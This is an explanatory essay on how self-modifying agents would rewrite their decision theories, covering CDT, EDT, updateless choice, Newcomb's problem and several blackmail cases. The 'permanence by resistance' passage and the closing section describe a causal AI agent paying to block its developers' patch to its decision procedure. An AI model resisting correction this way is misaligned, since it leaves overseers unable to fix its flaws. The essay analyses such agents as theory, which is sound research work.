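# Self-modification, updateless commitment and the permanence of an agent's first decision theory

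## What is a decision theory, and how could an agent replace its own?

A decision theory is a rule for choosing among acts based on what the chooser believes and wants. The chooser, which philosophers call an agent, may be a person, a firm or a computer program. Most of the debate in the field is about which rule is right. Another question is which decision theory an agent would keep, and which it would discard, if it could change how it makes decisions, as a program with access to its own source code can. The agent has to use its current theory to decide whether to replace it, so its first theory shapes all the later ones. This raises the worry that the first theory, including its flaws, is in some sense permanent.

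### Expected utility, priors and policies

The decision theories discussed here all score an act by its expected utility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* defines as a probability-weighted average of the utilities of the act's possible outcomes. An outcome's utility is a number representing how much the agent values it.

A hiker must decide whether to carry a raincoat. She rates a dry walk without the coat at 10, a dry walk with it at 8, a wet walk with it at 6 and a wet walk without it at 0. It rains on one day in five. That 20 percent is her prior, the probability she assigns before taking a given piece of evidence into account. On the prior alone, carrying the coat gives an expected utility of 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 8 = 7.6. Leaving it behind gives 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 10 = 8, so she leaves it.

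Now suppose she owns a barometer, which falls before 80 percent of wet days but also before 20 percent of dry ones. Over 100 days, it falls before 16 of the 20 wet days and 16 of the 80 dry ones. When she sees it fall, her probability of rain should go from 20 percent to 50. This revision is called updating. At 50 percent, the coat scores 7 and going without scores 5, so she takes it. When the barometer holds steady, she leaves the coat at home, since only 4 of those 68 days turn out wet.

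She could have made the same choices by picking a policy before looking at the barometer. A policy is a complete plan that assigns an act to every observation she might make. With two readings and two acts, there are four policies. Under her prior, never carrying the coat scores 8, always carrying it 7.6, carrying it only when the barometer falls 8.64, and carrying it only when the barometer holds steady 6.96. The best policy is to carry the coat only when the barometer falls, which is what she would have done by updating. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, point out that the two methods usually agree.

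The two routes can lead to different choices when somebody else's behavior depends on the agent's policy. Nothing about the barometer depends on what the hiker plans to do with its reading, but a person might forecast her plan and act on the forecast. Updateless decision theory (UDT) is named for how it handles such cases. Under UDT, an agent should do what the best policy prescribes, judging policies by its prior rather than its updated beliefs.

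### Newcomb's problem

The hiker's act does not affect the weather, but many acts do change the odds. In the Stanford entry's example, a student decides not to study because he reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail. He ignores that studying raises his chance of passing. An expected utility calculation needs the probability of each outcome *if* the agent performs the act, and the main dispute in decision theory is about how to interpret that "if".

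Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule that an agent should choose the act that would be the best news about the world. The agent judges each act by the probabilities it would assign to outcomes on learning that it had performed that act. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule that an agent should choose the act with the best expected causal effects, so an outcome counts in an act's favor only if the act would help bring it about. The two rules agree in the student's case, but they can disagree when an act is evidence of something it does not cause. In the same way, if a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will too, though the first toss does not influence the second.

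MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, express the contrast in symbols. If we leave out what the agent has already observed, an evidential agent picks the decision *d* that maximizes E[U | D = d], its expected utility given the news that its decision is *d*. A causal agent maximizes E[U | do(D = d)]. The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causal models, and means that the agent fixes its act directly in its model of the world, recalculates whatever the act causally affects, and leaves every other probability unchanged.

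The standard case in which the two rules clash is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after its inventor, the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. Before the agent chooses, a predictor forecasts the choice and puts the million in the opaque box if and only if she expects the agent to take only that box.

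| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) works through the version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor is right 99 percent of the time. To an evidential agent, taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there, so the act is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both is strong evidence that the million is not there, so that act is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, and the agent takes one box.

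A causal agent reasons that nothing it does now can change the contents of the opaque box. Let *p* be its probability that the million is inside. Taking one box is worth *p* × $1,000,000. Taking both is worth *p* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000, which is $1,000 more whatever *p* is, so the agent takes both. The predictor can foresee this and leave the opaque box empty, so the agent typically gets $1,000.

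This clash arises even when the predictor is far from perfect. With these sums, the evidential agent takes one box whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05 percent, while the causal agent takes both at any accuracy. People seldom meet good predictors of their choices, but MacDermott and colleagues expect AI systems to meet them more often, because other agents can copy or inspect a system's source code or its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behavior).

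### Commitment

All of this assumes that the predictor has already made its forecast. If the causal agent hears about the game before the predictor has studied it, its behavior can still affect the forecast. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, a long article from an explanatory wiki, describes such an agent paying an assistant $100 to stand by with a gun and threaten to shoot it if it takes the transparent box. If the threat is credible and the predictor takes it into account, the agent raises its expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,000, less the fee, so the arrangement is worthwhile on purely causal grounds.

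The agent has made a commitment, which is a choice now that fixes what it will do later, even if it would then prefer otherwise. Once the boxes are in place, the agent would pay another $100 to send the assistant away if someone unexpectedly gave it the chance, because taking both boxes is once more worth an extra $1,000. Its desires are the same as before, but the forecast is now in its past, and an agent that reasons causally treats the past as beyond its influence.

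Causal decision theorists can accept both parts of this story by holding, as the Stanford entry describes, that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box but irrational to take one box when the time comes.

### Self-modification as an ordinary act

An agent that can edit its own decision procedure doesn't need the gunman, because it can install a procedure that takes one box. Self-modification here means that an agent changes the procedure that will make its later decisions, or builds another agent to make them.

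Soares and Fallenstein, citing the philosopher Brian Skyrms, observe that choosing a decision procedure is itself a decision problem. The agent has no neutral standpoint from which to compare procedures, so it compares them as it would any other options, using its current interpretation of "if". A causal agent asks what installing a given procedure would cause, while an evidential agent asks how good the news would be that it had installed that procedure.

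*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives a formal model of this. Each action has two parts, something the agent does to the world and the name of the policy that will choose its next action. The current policy always chooses both, so the initial policy chooses the first action and the policy that takes over from it. An agent leaves itself unchanged by naming the policy it is already running. Learning does not count as self-modification in this model, because an agent can respond to new information without changing its policy, as when a hiker reaches for her coat because the barometer has fallen and is still following the plan she had before she looked.

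Their examples include the Gödel machine, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that may rewrite any part of its code once it has proved that the rewrite raises its expected utility. They also include a humanoid robot that plugs itself into a terminal to patch its software, and a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer. Modest versions already exist. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) presents a programming system that edits its own codebase, and its score on a sample of software tasks rose from 17 to 53 percent as it made these edits. The edits were meant to increase speed, lower cost and improve scores, not to change the system's decision theory.

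Everitt and colleagues, who focus mostly on goals, prove that an agent will in effect not modify itself if it foresees the consequences of doing so and judges the future by its current utility function. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) reaches a similar result for an agent that changes itself only for a strict gain. The intuition is that a future self with different goals would serve the agent's current goals less well.

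The argument does not carry over to decision theories. Everitt and colleagues assume that what the agent observes never depends on how it has modified itself, which they think reasonable if the agent's internals are shielded from its surroundings. Newcomb's predictor violates that assumption. She decides what to put in the box based on the procedure she expects the agent to use, so an agent can have good reason, by its current goals, to change how it pursues them.

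### Reflective stability

Arbital's *Reflective stability* calls an agent reflectively stable in some respect if, when it can choose how to build a successor or modify its own code, it will only build a successor that thinks similarly in that respect. By extension, a decision theory is reflectively stable if an agent that follows it would not replace it when given the chance.

The definition treats building a new agent and editing oneself as the same choice, because in both cases the agent chooses which procedure will make certain later decisions. The expected utility of that choice depends on what those decisions will be. Whether the procedure runs on the old hardware or on a new machine matters only if it changes the outcomes.

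A stable agent must be unwilling to adopt a different design, as well as willing to keep its own. Arbital's example of an agent that fails this test is one that accepts any plan whose expected utility is good enough. It would approve a successor of the same kind, but it might also approve one that always looks for the best plan, if it expected good enough results from that. Stability also does not show that an agent is good. An agent that values only the number of paperclips in the world builds only successors with the same value, so it is stable in that respect.

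An agent can also be stable in one respect but not in another. The causal agent that hired the gunman has no reason to change its desire for money. But if it expects to meet predictors, it has a motive to replace CDT with a successor theory, known as Son-of-CDT. A causal agent would lack that motive if it were certain that it would never meet a predictor, or anything else that correlates with its choices without being caused by them.

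### What "permanent" can mean

A decision theory has *permanence by choice* when the agent could change it but would not. This is reflective stability considered over time. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, describes how this can hold for rival designs, with each AI preferring to keep the property it already has. In such cases, self-improvement does not make the designs converge, and whatever determined an AI's initial property also determines which one it ends up with.

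A decision theory has *permanence by resistance* if an agent using it would act to stop someone else from changing it. Soares and Fallenstein describe a CDT agent that expects a blackmailer to exploit its original source code, and argue that it might pay a significant sum to avoid a patch that would make it refuse the demand. This is a little surprising, because CDT lacks permanence by choice wherever there are predictors. An agent can be eager to rewrite itself in one way and still resist a different rewrite. An agent might also see no reason to change itself and yet let its designers change it.

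*Permanence in fact* depends on ability, not preference. A theory is permanent in this sense when nobody, including the agent, can change it, perhaps because no one can reach the code or because the agent has bound itself with a device it cannot undo. The gunman falls well short of this, because $100 sends him away. The rover shows that wanting to stay the same does not prevent a rock from changing an agent. Humans have roughly the opposite problem. Everitt and colleagues remark that people lack the knowledge and technology to make more than crude changes to their own brains, even though they might like to make finer ones.

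An early choice of decision theory could be permanent in any of these ways or in none of them. CDT looks like the least permanent theory, because a causal agent that expects to face predictors will want to replace it as soon as it can, though its successor may still keep some of CDT. An updateless agent seems to have no motive to rewrite itself, so it would keep its theory along with whatever prior it started with. In both cases, it is an open question whether the agent's own preferences are enough to make its first theory last, or whether that also takes resistance to change or an inability to change. An agent that judges by its current theory may find nothing to regret, so calling the permanence a loss requires some other standard, such as the aims of the people who built the agent or the evidence that arrived after it committed itself.

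## What would causal and evidential decision theorists turn themselves into?

A causal agent that expects to meet predictors has a motive to rewrite itself. Soares and Fallenstein argue that its starting theory still affects what it becomes, because it would not adopt whichever theory handles predictors best. They work out what the agent would become by having it play a game against its own copy.

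### A game against a copy

The game is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players who cannot communicate each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. In this version the players are identical deterministic programs, so they must make the same move, and both players know this about themselves and each other.

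A causal agent in this game defects. Its move has no effect on the other program's move, so it assigns a fixed probability *p* to the other cooperating. Cooperating is then worth 2*p*, and defecting is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1, which is 1 more whatever *p* is. The copy reasons the same way, so both defect and each gets 1, when mutual cooperation would have given each 2.

Soares and Fallenstein then give the agent some warning. Events run in this order:

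1. At *t* = 1, the agent has a chance to modify itself.
2. At *t* = 2, someone copies it.
3. At *t* = 3, each of the two programs has a chance to modify itself.
4. At *t* = 4, the two programs play the game.

At *t* = 1 there is only one program, and whatever the agent writes into it will end up in both players. If the agent installs a procedure that cooperates with its copy, it causes both players to cooperate and gets 2. If it leaves CDT in place, both will defect and it gets 1. So the agent rewrites itself, and it would accept any loss smaller than 1 for the chance to do so.

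Suppose it missed that chance and is still a causal agent at *t* = 3. The copy exists and will decide for itself whether to change. Let *q* be the probability that the copy will cooperate. If the agent rewrites itself to cooperate, it expects 2*q*, and if it leaves itself alone, it expects 2*q* + 1. This is the same calculation as in the game itself, made one step earlier, so the agent leaves itself alone. The copy does too, and each gets 1. The agent has overlooked that two identical programs must make the same choice about rewriting themselves.

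The reasoning at *t* = 3 would be sound for an outside programmer. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a programmer who could edit one of the programs after the copying should make it defect, because the other program would not change. The causal agent treats its own rewrite as if it were such an outside intervention.

The rewrite at *t* = 1 works only under two conditions that Soares and Fallenstein leave implicit. First, neither program can know whether it is the original. Otherwise a selfish agent would install the instruction "defect if you are the original, cooperate if you are the copy" and collect 3. Second, the new procedure must also govern what happens at *t* = 3. If the agent only wrote down a cooperative move and left later rewrites to CDT, each program would replace that move with defection as soon as it could.

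Soares and Fallenstein think it is prudent to cooperate even with an opponent who is guaranteed to make the same move only 90 percent of the time. With these payoffs, cooperating would bring 1.8 on average and defecting 1.2. Cooperating has the higher average as long as the moves match more than 75 percent of the time.

### Optimization targets

The agent's preferences stay the same throughout, yet it favors the rewrite at *t* = 1 and rejects it at *t* = 3. Soares and Fallenstein attribute the reversal to a change in the agent's *optimization target*, their term for its preferences combined with its method of working out what would happen if it acted differently. A causal agent works out consequences from the present onward and holds fixed whatever its present act does not influence. At *t* = 1 the agent can still influence the copy's behavior, but by *t* = 3 it can't, so it treats that behavior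 as fixed.

This gives the agent a reason to distrust its later self. The act it would choose under CDT at *t* = 4 is wrong when judged by the target it has at *t* = 1. The agent's remedy is to make its future self keep the earlier target.

From this, Soares and Fallenstein infer what the agent would install. A causal agent that can rewrite itself at time *t* would make itself choose, from then on, whatever would have been best according to a causal counterfactual constructed at time *t*. (A counterfactual is an answer to the question of what would happen if the agent did something.) Their rule is in words, but it translates into the notation for CDT. Let *m* be the modification time, π a policy, and Eₘ an expectation under the beliefs that the agent holds at *m*. Son-of-CDT is then the policy π that maximizes

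Eₘ[U | do(install π at *m*)].

The "do" marks what the successor takes itself to influence. A policy gets credit for everything that installing it at *m* would cause, including the forecasts of anyone who examines the agent afterward, but not for anything else, however closely it matches the agent's behavior.

The subscript on E marks which beliefs the successor uses to score policies. The successor can still learn, in the sense that its policy assigns different acts to different observations, but it does not rescore the policies with its updated beliefs. This can change what the agent does, unlike in the case of the hiker's barometer, because other people may respond to its plan. Soares and Fallenstein therefore describe choosing by policy, the "updateless" part of UDT, as essentially what CDT would recommend to prevent the drift.

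Arbital reaches the same result, but through logical decision theory (LDT), a family of theories under which an agent should choose as though it controlled the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is running. If a causal agent gains the ability to rewrite itself at 7 a.m., its successor will follow LDT about correlations that form after 7 a.m. and CDT about correlations that formed before. The agent does not need to know which problems lie ahead or add a special clause for Newcomb's problem, because a general rule covers any predictor who learns about its code after 7 a.m.

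### Newcomb's problem with a late scan and an early one

Suppose the agent can rewrite itself at 7 a.m. and will choose between the boxes at 9 a.m. The predictor scans the agent's code once and is right 99 percent of the time.

If the scan takes place at 8 a.m., the agent's rewrite can affect the forecast. Installing a one-boxing procedure, which takes only the opaque box, has the same effect as hiring the gunman and raises the agent's expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,000. The agent therefore installs it, and would pay up to $979,000 to do so.

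A contract can have the same effect as a rewrite. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, let an agent pay $300,000 for a contract that charges it another $2,000 if it takes both boxes. Under the contract, the second box brings in $1,000 and costs $2,000, so even an unmodified causal agent takes only one box. The causal agent signs if the offer comes before the prediction and declines if it comes after. An evidential agent declines in either case because it would take one box anyway.

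The scan could instead happen at 6 a.m., an hour before the rewrite. The predictor knows that the agent will have a chance to change itself at seven, and works out what it will have become by nine. The rewrite cannot affect the earlier scan, so the causal agent's usual argument for taking both boxes now applies to its choice of procedure, and it makes sure that it will take both. The predictor has foreseen this and left the opaque box empty, so the agent typically gets $1,000.

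Arbital stresses that the predictor is equally well informed in the two cases. Either way, she correctly predicts which procedure the agent will be running at nine and fills the opaque box according to what that procedure will do. The cases differ only in whether the rewrite causally influences her prediction. Yet the same successor takes one box if the predictor looked at eight and both boxes if she looked at six. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it cooperates with a clone made after seven and defects against a clone made before, even though the older clone had its own chance to rewrite itself at seven and arrived at the same procedure.

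### Causes and clocks

The formula defines the cut-off only by causes, though it is convenient to describe it as an hour of the day. A prediction can be made after the agent rewrites itself without being affected by the rewrite. Suppose a technician saves a snapshot of the agent's code at 6 a.m. and puts the file away. The agent rewrites itself at seven. At eight, a predictor who has never examined the agent opens the file, works out what the program in it would turn itself into, and fills the box accordingly.

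The predictor makes this forecast an hour after the rewrite but bases it only on the file, which the rewrite did not change. Installing a one-boxing procedure at seven therefore does not raise the causal probability that the million is in the box, so Son-of-CDT takes both boxes. Son-of-CDT would have taken only one box if the predictor had opened a fresh copy of the code at eight.

Arbital's *Son of CDT* says that the successor acts as if it controls only the things that correlate with its actions and are causally downstream of its creation. It will therefore also ignore its resemblance to a distant program that grew from the same original code if nothing it does can affect that program, no matter when that program makes its choice.

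An agent may not know whether a forecast came from an old file or a fresh scan. Taking one box gains it an expected $979,000 if the scan was fresh and loses it $1,000 if the file was old. These balance when the chance of a fresh scan is 1 in 980, so Son-of-CDT takes one box whenever the chance is higher. With stakes like these, it will take both boxes only when it is nearly certain that the forecast does not depend on the rewrite.

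Arbital adds that if Son-of-CDT creates further agents, they will all use the same original moment as their cut-off. This follows from the formula, because building another agent is one of the acts the policy covers, and the successor judges every such act by what installing the policy at *m* would have caused. A later cut-off would bring back the drift that the rewrite was meant to stop. An earlier one would lead the successor, for instance, to give up $1,000 to a predictor whose forecast, on this accounting, the policy could not affect.

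A CDT agent may therefore keep CDT only until its first chance to rewrite itself, but it would choose a successor for which the date of that rewrite always matters. That successor remains vulnerable to anyone who kept the original code, including a blackmailer who uses it to work out whether the agent would pay.

### Imitating a timeless decision-maker

An older claim seems to conflict with this result. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, proposes that an agent should regard its decision as the output of an abstract computation and take into account everything that depends on that output. A predictor who scanned the agent last week in effect ran the same computation, so a timeless decision-maker takes one box whenever the scan took place. Yudkowsky claims that a causal or evidential agent, if able to modify itself, would choose to imitate a timeless decision-maker "on a large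 class of problems".

Suppose a causal agent can only keep CDT for good or imitate a timeless decision-maker for good, which are the two options the claim compares. It expects imitation to gain $979,000 in each Newcomb problem where the scan comes after the rewrite, and to lose $1,000 in each one where the scan came before. By the same arithmetic as for the forecast of unknown origin, the agent imitates in a large class of problems, since it only has to expect more than one game in 980 to involve a late scan.

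An agent that can install anything it likes would do better, by its own standards, to copy the timeless decision-maker only where the forecast is an effect of the rewrite and take both boxes everywhere else, which saves $1,000 on every early scan. Yudkowsky argues that a causal agent would prefer an algorithm with a patch for Newcomb's problem to its present one, but adds that it might prefer some third algorithm to both, which allows for this option.

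Yudkowsky's discussion of an idealized agent called Gloria also fits the cut-off. Gloria always makes the kind of choice that does best for agents who make it. He compares her with causal agents who can bind themselves by firm resolutions. If everyone hears about a Newcomb problem in advance, she does no better than they do. She does better when the causal agents learn which problem they are in only after the predictor has moved, because by then they see no point in making a resolution. An agent that has replaced its whole decision procedure is better off than one that makes resolutions case by case, since it is prepared for problems it has not heard of. But it cannot match Gloria's result against a predictor whose information predates the rewrite.

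### How the expected problems shape the successor

Arbital's description of the successor assumes that other agents respond only to what an agent does or would do, but they might instead care how it makes its choices. In Yudkowsky's Alphabetical Box problem, an opaque box labeled A holds a million dollars if and only if a predictor believes that the agent will choose between the boxes by alphabetical order. If the predictor expects the agent to pick A by weighing the consequences, the box is empty.

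A causal agent that expected to be rewarded for choosing alphabetically would turn itself into an alphabetizer, at least for the occasion. Yudkowsky describes a program that maximizes expected utility unless it faces two labeled boxes between 7 and 8 a.m. on July 3, 2109, in which case it takes the alphabetically first one without calculating anything. In a grimmer version of the problem, a superintelligence threatens to kill the agent's daughter unless the agent chooses alphabetically. In problems like these, two programs that make identical choices can receive different rewards, so the agent has to maximize over programs and not only over policies.

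"Son-of-CDT" refers to whatever decision procedure a CDT agent would adopt in place of CDT, which depends on the problems the agent expects when it rewrites itself. An agent that expected to be rewarded for choosing options by alphabetical order might adopt a procedure that nobody would recognize as a descendant of CDT. Whether this tells us anything about the merits of CDT is a separate dispute.

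What an agent turns itself into also depends on its values. Yudkowsky imagines a causal agent so proud of its way of thinking that it would refuse to become a one-boxer however much it would gain, even before the predictor has acted. It keeps CDT because it attaches enormous utility to using CDT. The derivation of the successor concerns agents that care about outcomes and not about which method they use.

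### Evidential Blackmail

Newcomb's problem gives an evidential agent no reason to modify itself, because the agent already takes one box whether the scan was early or late. Soares and Fallenstein's Evidential Blackmail problem does give it a reason.

An artificial agent has grown rich on the stock market. Rumors surround the chief executive of a company it has invested in, and the agent assigns a 0.4 percent chance to a scandal that would force him out and cost the agent $150 million. A researcher has the agent's source code, can predict its behavior perfectly, and has a reputation for honesty. She finds out whether there is a scandal and predicts whether the agent would pay her $100 million if it received a certain message. She sends the message only if there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. The message explains all of this and asks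 for the money.

An evidential agent that receives the message considers what each response would tell it about the scandal. If it pays, there is no scandal, and it loses $100 million. If it refuses, there is a scandal, and it loses $150 million. So it pays. A causal agent refuses, because the scandal has either happened or not, and paying doesn't change that.

The evidential agent's mistake shows up when policies are compared before any message arrives.

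| Policy | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | Message arrives, agent loses $100 million | No message, agent loses $150 million | $100.2 million |
| Refuse if asked | No message, no loss | Message arrives, agent loses $150 million | $0.6 million |

The scandal is equally likely in both rows. The only effect of being willing to pay is that the message arrives when there is no scandal, so the agent hands over $100 million almost every time. Arbital has a version with smaller sums, in which a letter writer asks a landlord for $1,000 and the possible bad news is $1,000,000 of termite damage. People who have publicly declared themselves evidential decision theorists make good targets for such letters, while the writer would have no reason to send one to a causal agent.

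Some philosophers have defended EDT against the charge that it leads agents to manage the news in this way. Soares and Fallenstein mention Ellery Eells, who argued that an evidential agent with enough self-knowledge usually avoids doing this. If a hidden urge links an act to bad news, an agent that detects the urge has the news before it acts, so the act gives it no further evidence. Soares and Fallenstein say this defense does not help here, because the link is the researcher's prediction of the agent's final decision, which the agent does not know until it has made it.

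Another reply is that the researcher might make her prediction by running a copy of the agent, so an agent reading the message could not be sure whether it was the copy. If it were, refusing would keep the real agent from getting the message in the likely case where there is no scandal. An evidential agent that took this possibility seriously enough might refuse without rewriting itself. The reply would not help if the researcher made her prediction by reading the agent's code and proving what it would do.

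### The evidential agent's successor

Before the message arrives, an evidential agent would pay up to $99.6 million to rewrite itself. It expects to lose $0.6 million given that it has installed a refusing policy, and $100.2 million given that it has left itself as it is. Once the message has arrived, the same rewrite would imply that there is a scandal, so the agent keeps its procedure and pays.

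Soares and Fallenstein say only that EDT is unstable under self-modification for reasons similar to CDT's, and do not work out what its successor would be. Their method can be carried over by replacing the causal counterfactual with ordinary conditioning. The successor is then the policy π that maximizes

Eₘ[U | the agent installs π at *m*].

Without the "do", it no longer matters whether the rewrite causes the forecast. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem the predictor scans the agent at six and the agent rewrites itself at seven. For an evidential agent, installing a one-boxing procedure at seven is strong evidence that the predictor foresaw one-boxing at six, so the procedure is worth $990,000. EDT's successor therefore takes one box whether the prediction came before or after the rewrite. It also refuses to pay in Evidential Blackmail, even if the researcher studied the code and made her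 prediction before the rewrite, provided that the agent rewrote itself before learning whether a message was coming.

The evidential agent does freeze its beliefs. Everitt and colleagues describe a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent may look into the opaque box after the prediction is made but before choosing. An evidential agent refuses to look, because once it has seen the contents, its choice gives it no further evidence about them, and it will take both boxes. If it can rewrite itself before looking, it will install a successor, son-of-EDT, that takes only the opaque box whatever it sees. By the agent's present beliefs, that policy is worth $990,000, while always taking both boxes is worth $11,000. The successor can then look into the box and will still leave the $1,000 behind, even if the opaque box is empty and it gets nothing.

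For a rewrite to be useful, a causal agent has to rewrite itself before the predictor gets her information, while an evidential agent has to do so before it gets its own information.

Both successors use the beliefs the agent had when it modified itself, as a problem called counterfactual mugging illustrates. An agent has lost a coin toss and must decide whether to pay a predictor who, if the agent had won, would have rewarded it for being the type that pays. The entry *updateless decision theory* on the forum LessWrong notes that causal and evidential agents both refuse if asked after losing, but would see the value of agreeing if asked before the toss. Agreeing looks good only to an agent that still gives weight to winning, so to carry out the agreement, either successor must keep choosing by the beliefs it had before the coin landed.

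In the following comparison, the agent rewrites itself before it sees into any box or receives any message.

| Problem | CDT | CDT's successor | EDT | EDT's successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb, scan after the rewrite | Both boxes | One box | One box | One box |
| Newcomb, scan before the rewrite | Both boxes | Both boxes | One box | One box |
| Newcomb, scan before the rewrite, contents visible at the time of choice | Both boxes | Both boxes | Both boxes | One box |
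| Prisoner's Dilemma, copy made before the rewrite | Defect | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Evidential Blackmail | Refuse | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |

### Correlations that EDT's successor keeps

EDT's successor does better than EDT in every row where the two differ, but it keeps some of the problems that come from treating acts as evidence. Which problems remain depends on which correlations already hold when the agent rewrites itself.

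Yudkowsky's Newcomb's Soda is a case where the rewrite comes early enough. Subjects in a trial will drink one of two sodas, assigned at random with even odds. One produces an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and its drinkers will later receive a million dollars. The other produces an unconscious desire for vanilla, and its drinkers will receive nothing for it. After drinking the soda, each subject will pick an ice cream, and anyone who eats vanilla will get $1,000. Ninety percent of the people who chose each flavor had drunk the matching soda.

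At the freezer, an evidential agent calculates that chocolate is worth $900,000 and vanilla $101,000, so it eats chocolate. Eating chocolate forfeits $1,000 and has no effect on which soda it drank. If the agent can commit before drinking, it commits to vanilla. A decision made then is no evidence about which soda the experimenters will assign, so vanilla is worth $501,000 and chocolate $500,000. This problem has no predictor, so an evidential agent can have reason to rewrite itself even when nobody forecasts its choices.

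Things are different when the hidden cause is already at work. Everitt and colleagues discuss a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. Petting a kitten is pleasant and harmless, but it is evidence of having the parasite, so an evidential agent doesn't do it. If the parasite also inclines its hosts to install kitten-petting procedures, then installing one is also evidence of having the parasite. An evidential agent that rewrites itself at that stage would create a successor that never pets kittens.

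Evidential agents can go further wrong when they judge whole policies. In a longer version of the problem, the agent may first pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. Everitt and colleagues show two natural ways to extend EDT to a sequence of choices. An agent that treats only its next act as evidence goes to the doctor, but one that treats its entire future policy as evidence notices that it would not pet a kitten if it met one, takes this as a sign of good health, and stays at home. An evidential agent that chooses a successor is choosing a whole policy at once, so it is liable to reason in the second way. CDT has only one natural extension to sequences of choices, because a causal agent does not treat its own future acts as evidence.

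None of this makes the two agents' successors converge. A causal agent and an evidential agent might have the same beliefs and the same desire for money, both be able to rewrite themselves at seven, and both be due to face a predictor who scanned them at six. The causal agent would calculate that installing the evidential agent's successor would cost it $1,000, while the evidential agent would calculate that installing the causal agent's successor would cost it $979,000. Each makes the change that its own theory favors, and neither successor has any reason to move toward the other later.

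## Where does the rewritten causal agent still lose, and would it repair this?

In Newcomb's problem with an early scan, Son-of-CDT misses out on a million dollars. The same cut-off can also cost it money it already has, as Soares and Fallenstein show with a blackmail case. In the ordinary version, a causal agent can protect itself by rewriting itself in time, but they change one detail so that the agent no longer sees any point in doing so.

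### Retro Blackmail

The ordinary version has the same characters as Evidential Blackmail, a rich trading agent and an honest researcher who can predict it perfectly from its source code. This time, she has written a computer virus that would crash the market and cost her and the agent $150 million each. Once released, the virus lies dormant for a day, and the agent can stop it only by sending her $100 million. She is very risk-averse, so she releases it only if she is quite sure the agent will pay.

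A causal agent that finds the virus already released would rather lose $100 million than $150 million, so it pays. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. If the agent were going to refuse, she would not release it. An agent that hears of the scheme before she takes its code will therefore install a procedure that refuses.

In Retro Blackmail, the researcher has the agent's *original* source code, and the agent knows this. The agent can modify itself after she gets the code but before she decides whether to release the virus. She knows this, and uses the original code to work out whether the agent will modify itself and whether the resulting agent will pay.

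The chance comes before her decision, but her forecast starts from a file that the agent cannot change, and Son-of-CDT credits a policy only for what installing it would cause. So the agent leaves itself vulnerable to her. She foresees this and releases the virus, and the agent pays $100 million. Soares and Fallenstein add that the agent would decline the chance even if it came before she got the file, as long as the file was going to contain the original code.

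### Two arguments about the patch

Soares and Fallenstein describe how a causal agent would argue against "the patch", a modification that would make it refuse all such demands. The researcher bases her decision on an "instance" of the agent that she reconstructs from the original code. The agent treats the instance's choice as independent of its own, so there are four possible losses.

| | Instance would apply the patch, so no virus | Instance would not, so the virus comes |
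|---|---|---|
| Agent applies the patch | $0 | $150 million |
| Agent leaves itself alone | $0 | $100 million |

If the instance would apply the patch, nothing the agent does now matters. If it wouldn't, the virus is coming and the agent is better off able to pay. So the agent leaves itself alone, which is never worse and may be better.

The rival argument is that the instance will reach the same conclusion as the agent, because it runs the same code and faces the same question. This rules out two of the four cells, those in which only one of them applies the patch. The agent can then either apply the patch and lose nothing or leave it off and lose $100 million, so an agent that reasons this way applies it. The researcher finds the same reasoning in the original code and never releases the virus.

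Both arguments assume the same payoffs and the same perfect predictor. They differ over whether an agent comparing its options may hold fixed a choice that is certain to match its own. Soares and Fallenstein want a decision theory that captures the rival argument, but concede that nobody has a fully satisfactory formal account of it. Choosing a whole policy in advance is not enough, because a version of CDT that does this still judges policies by their causal effects and so still pays in Retro Blackmail. The agent would also have to ask what follows if its *algorithm* gives a particular answer wherever it is running.

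### What the agent would pay to avoid the patch

Now suppose somebody else is about to apply the patch, and the agent can pay to prevent it. Soares and Fallenstein say in a footnote that it might pay $49 million. Their agent is certain that the instance would avoid the patch, and therefore that the virus is coming. It expects to lose $150 million with the patch and $100 million without it, so any price below the $50 million difference seems worth paying.

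The figure depends on that certainty. If the agent assigns probability *r* to the instance avoiding the patch, it will pay up to *r* × $50 million, which is $25 million at even odds. Soares and Fallenstein say that *r* could consistently be 1, depending on how one draws the causal graph. The agent does avoid the patch, so if it takes its own behavior as a guide to the instance's, its belief is confirmed. The opposite belief is less stable, because an agent that was sure the instance would apply the patch would be indifferent about applying it, and the slightest doubt would make it decline.

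The agent spends $49 million to avoid the patch and then pays the researcher $100 million, for a total loss of $149 million. An agent that had followed the rival argument would have lost nothing.

Soares and Fallenstein use the case to answer the natural suggestion that programmers could build a capable system with a flawed decision theory and let it fix the flaw itself. The causal agent will fix part of the flaw but will give up resources to protect the rest, and its successor, which uses the same cut-off, will protect it too. The remaining flaw becomes permanent because the agent resists its removal, so developers who want to patch it have reason to expect opposition.

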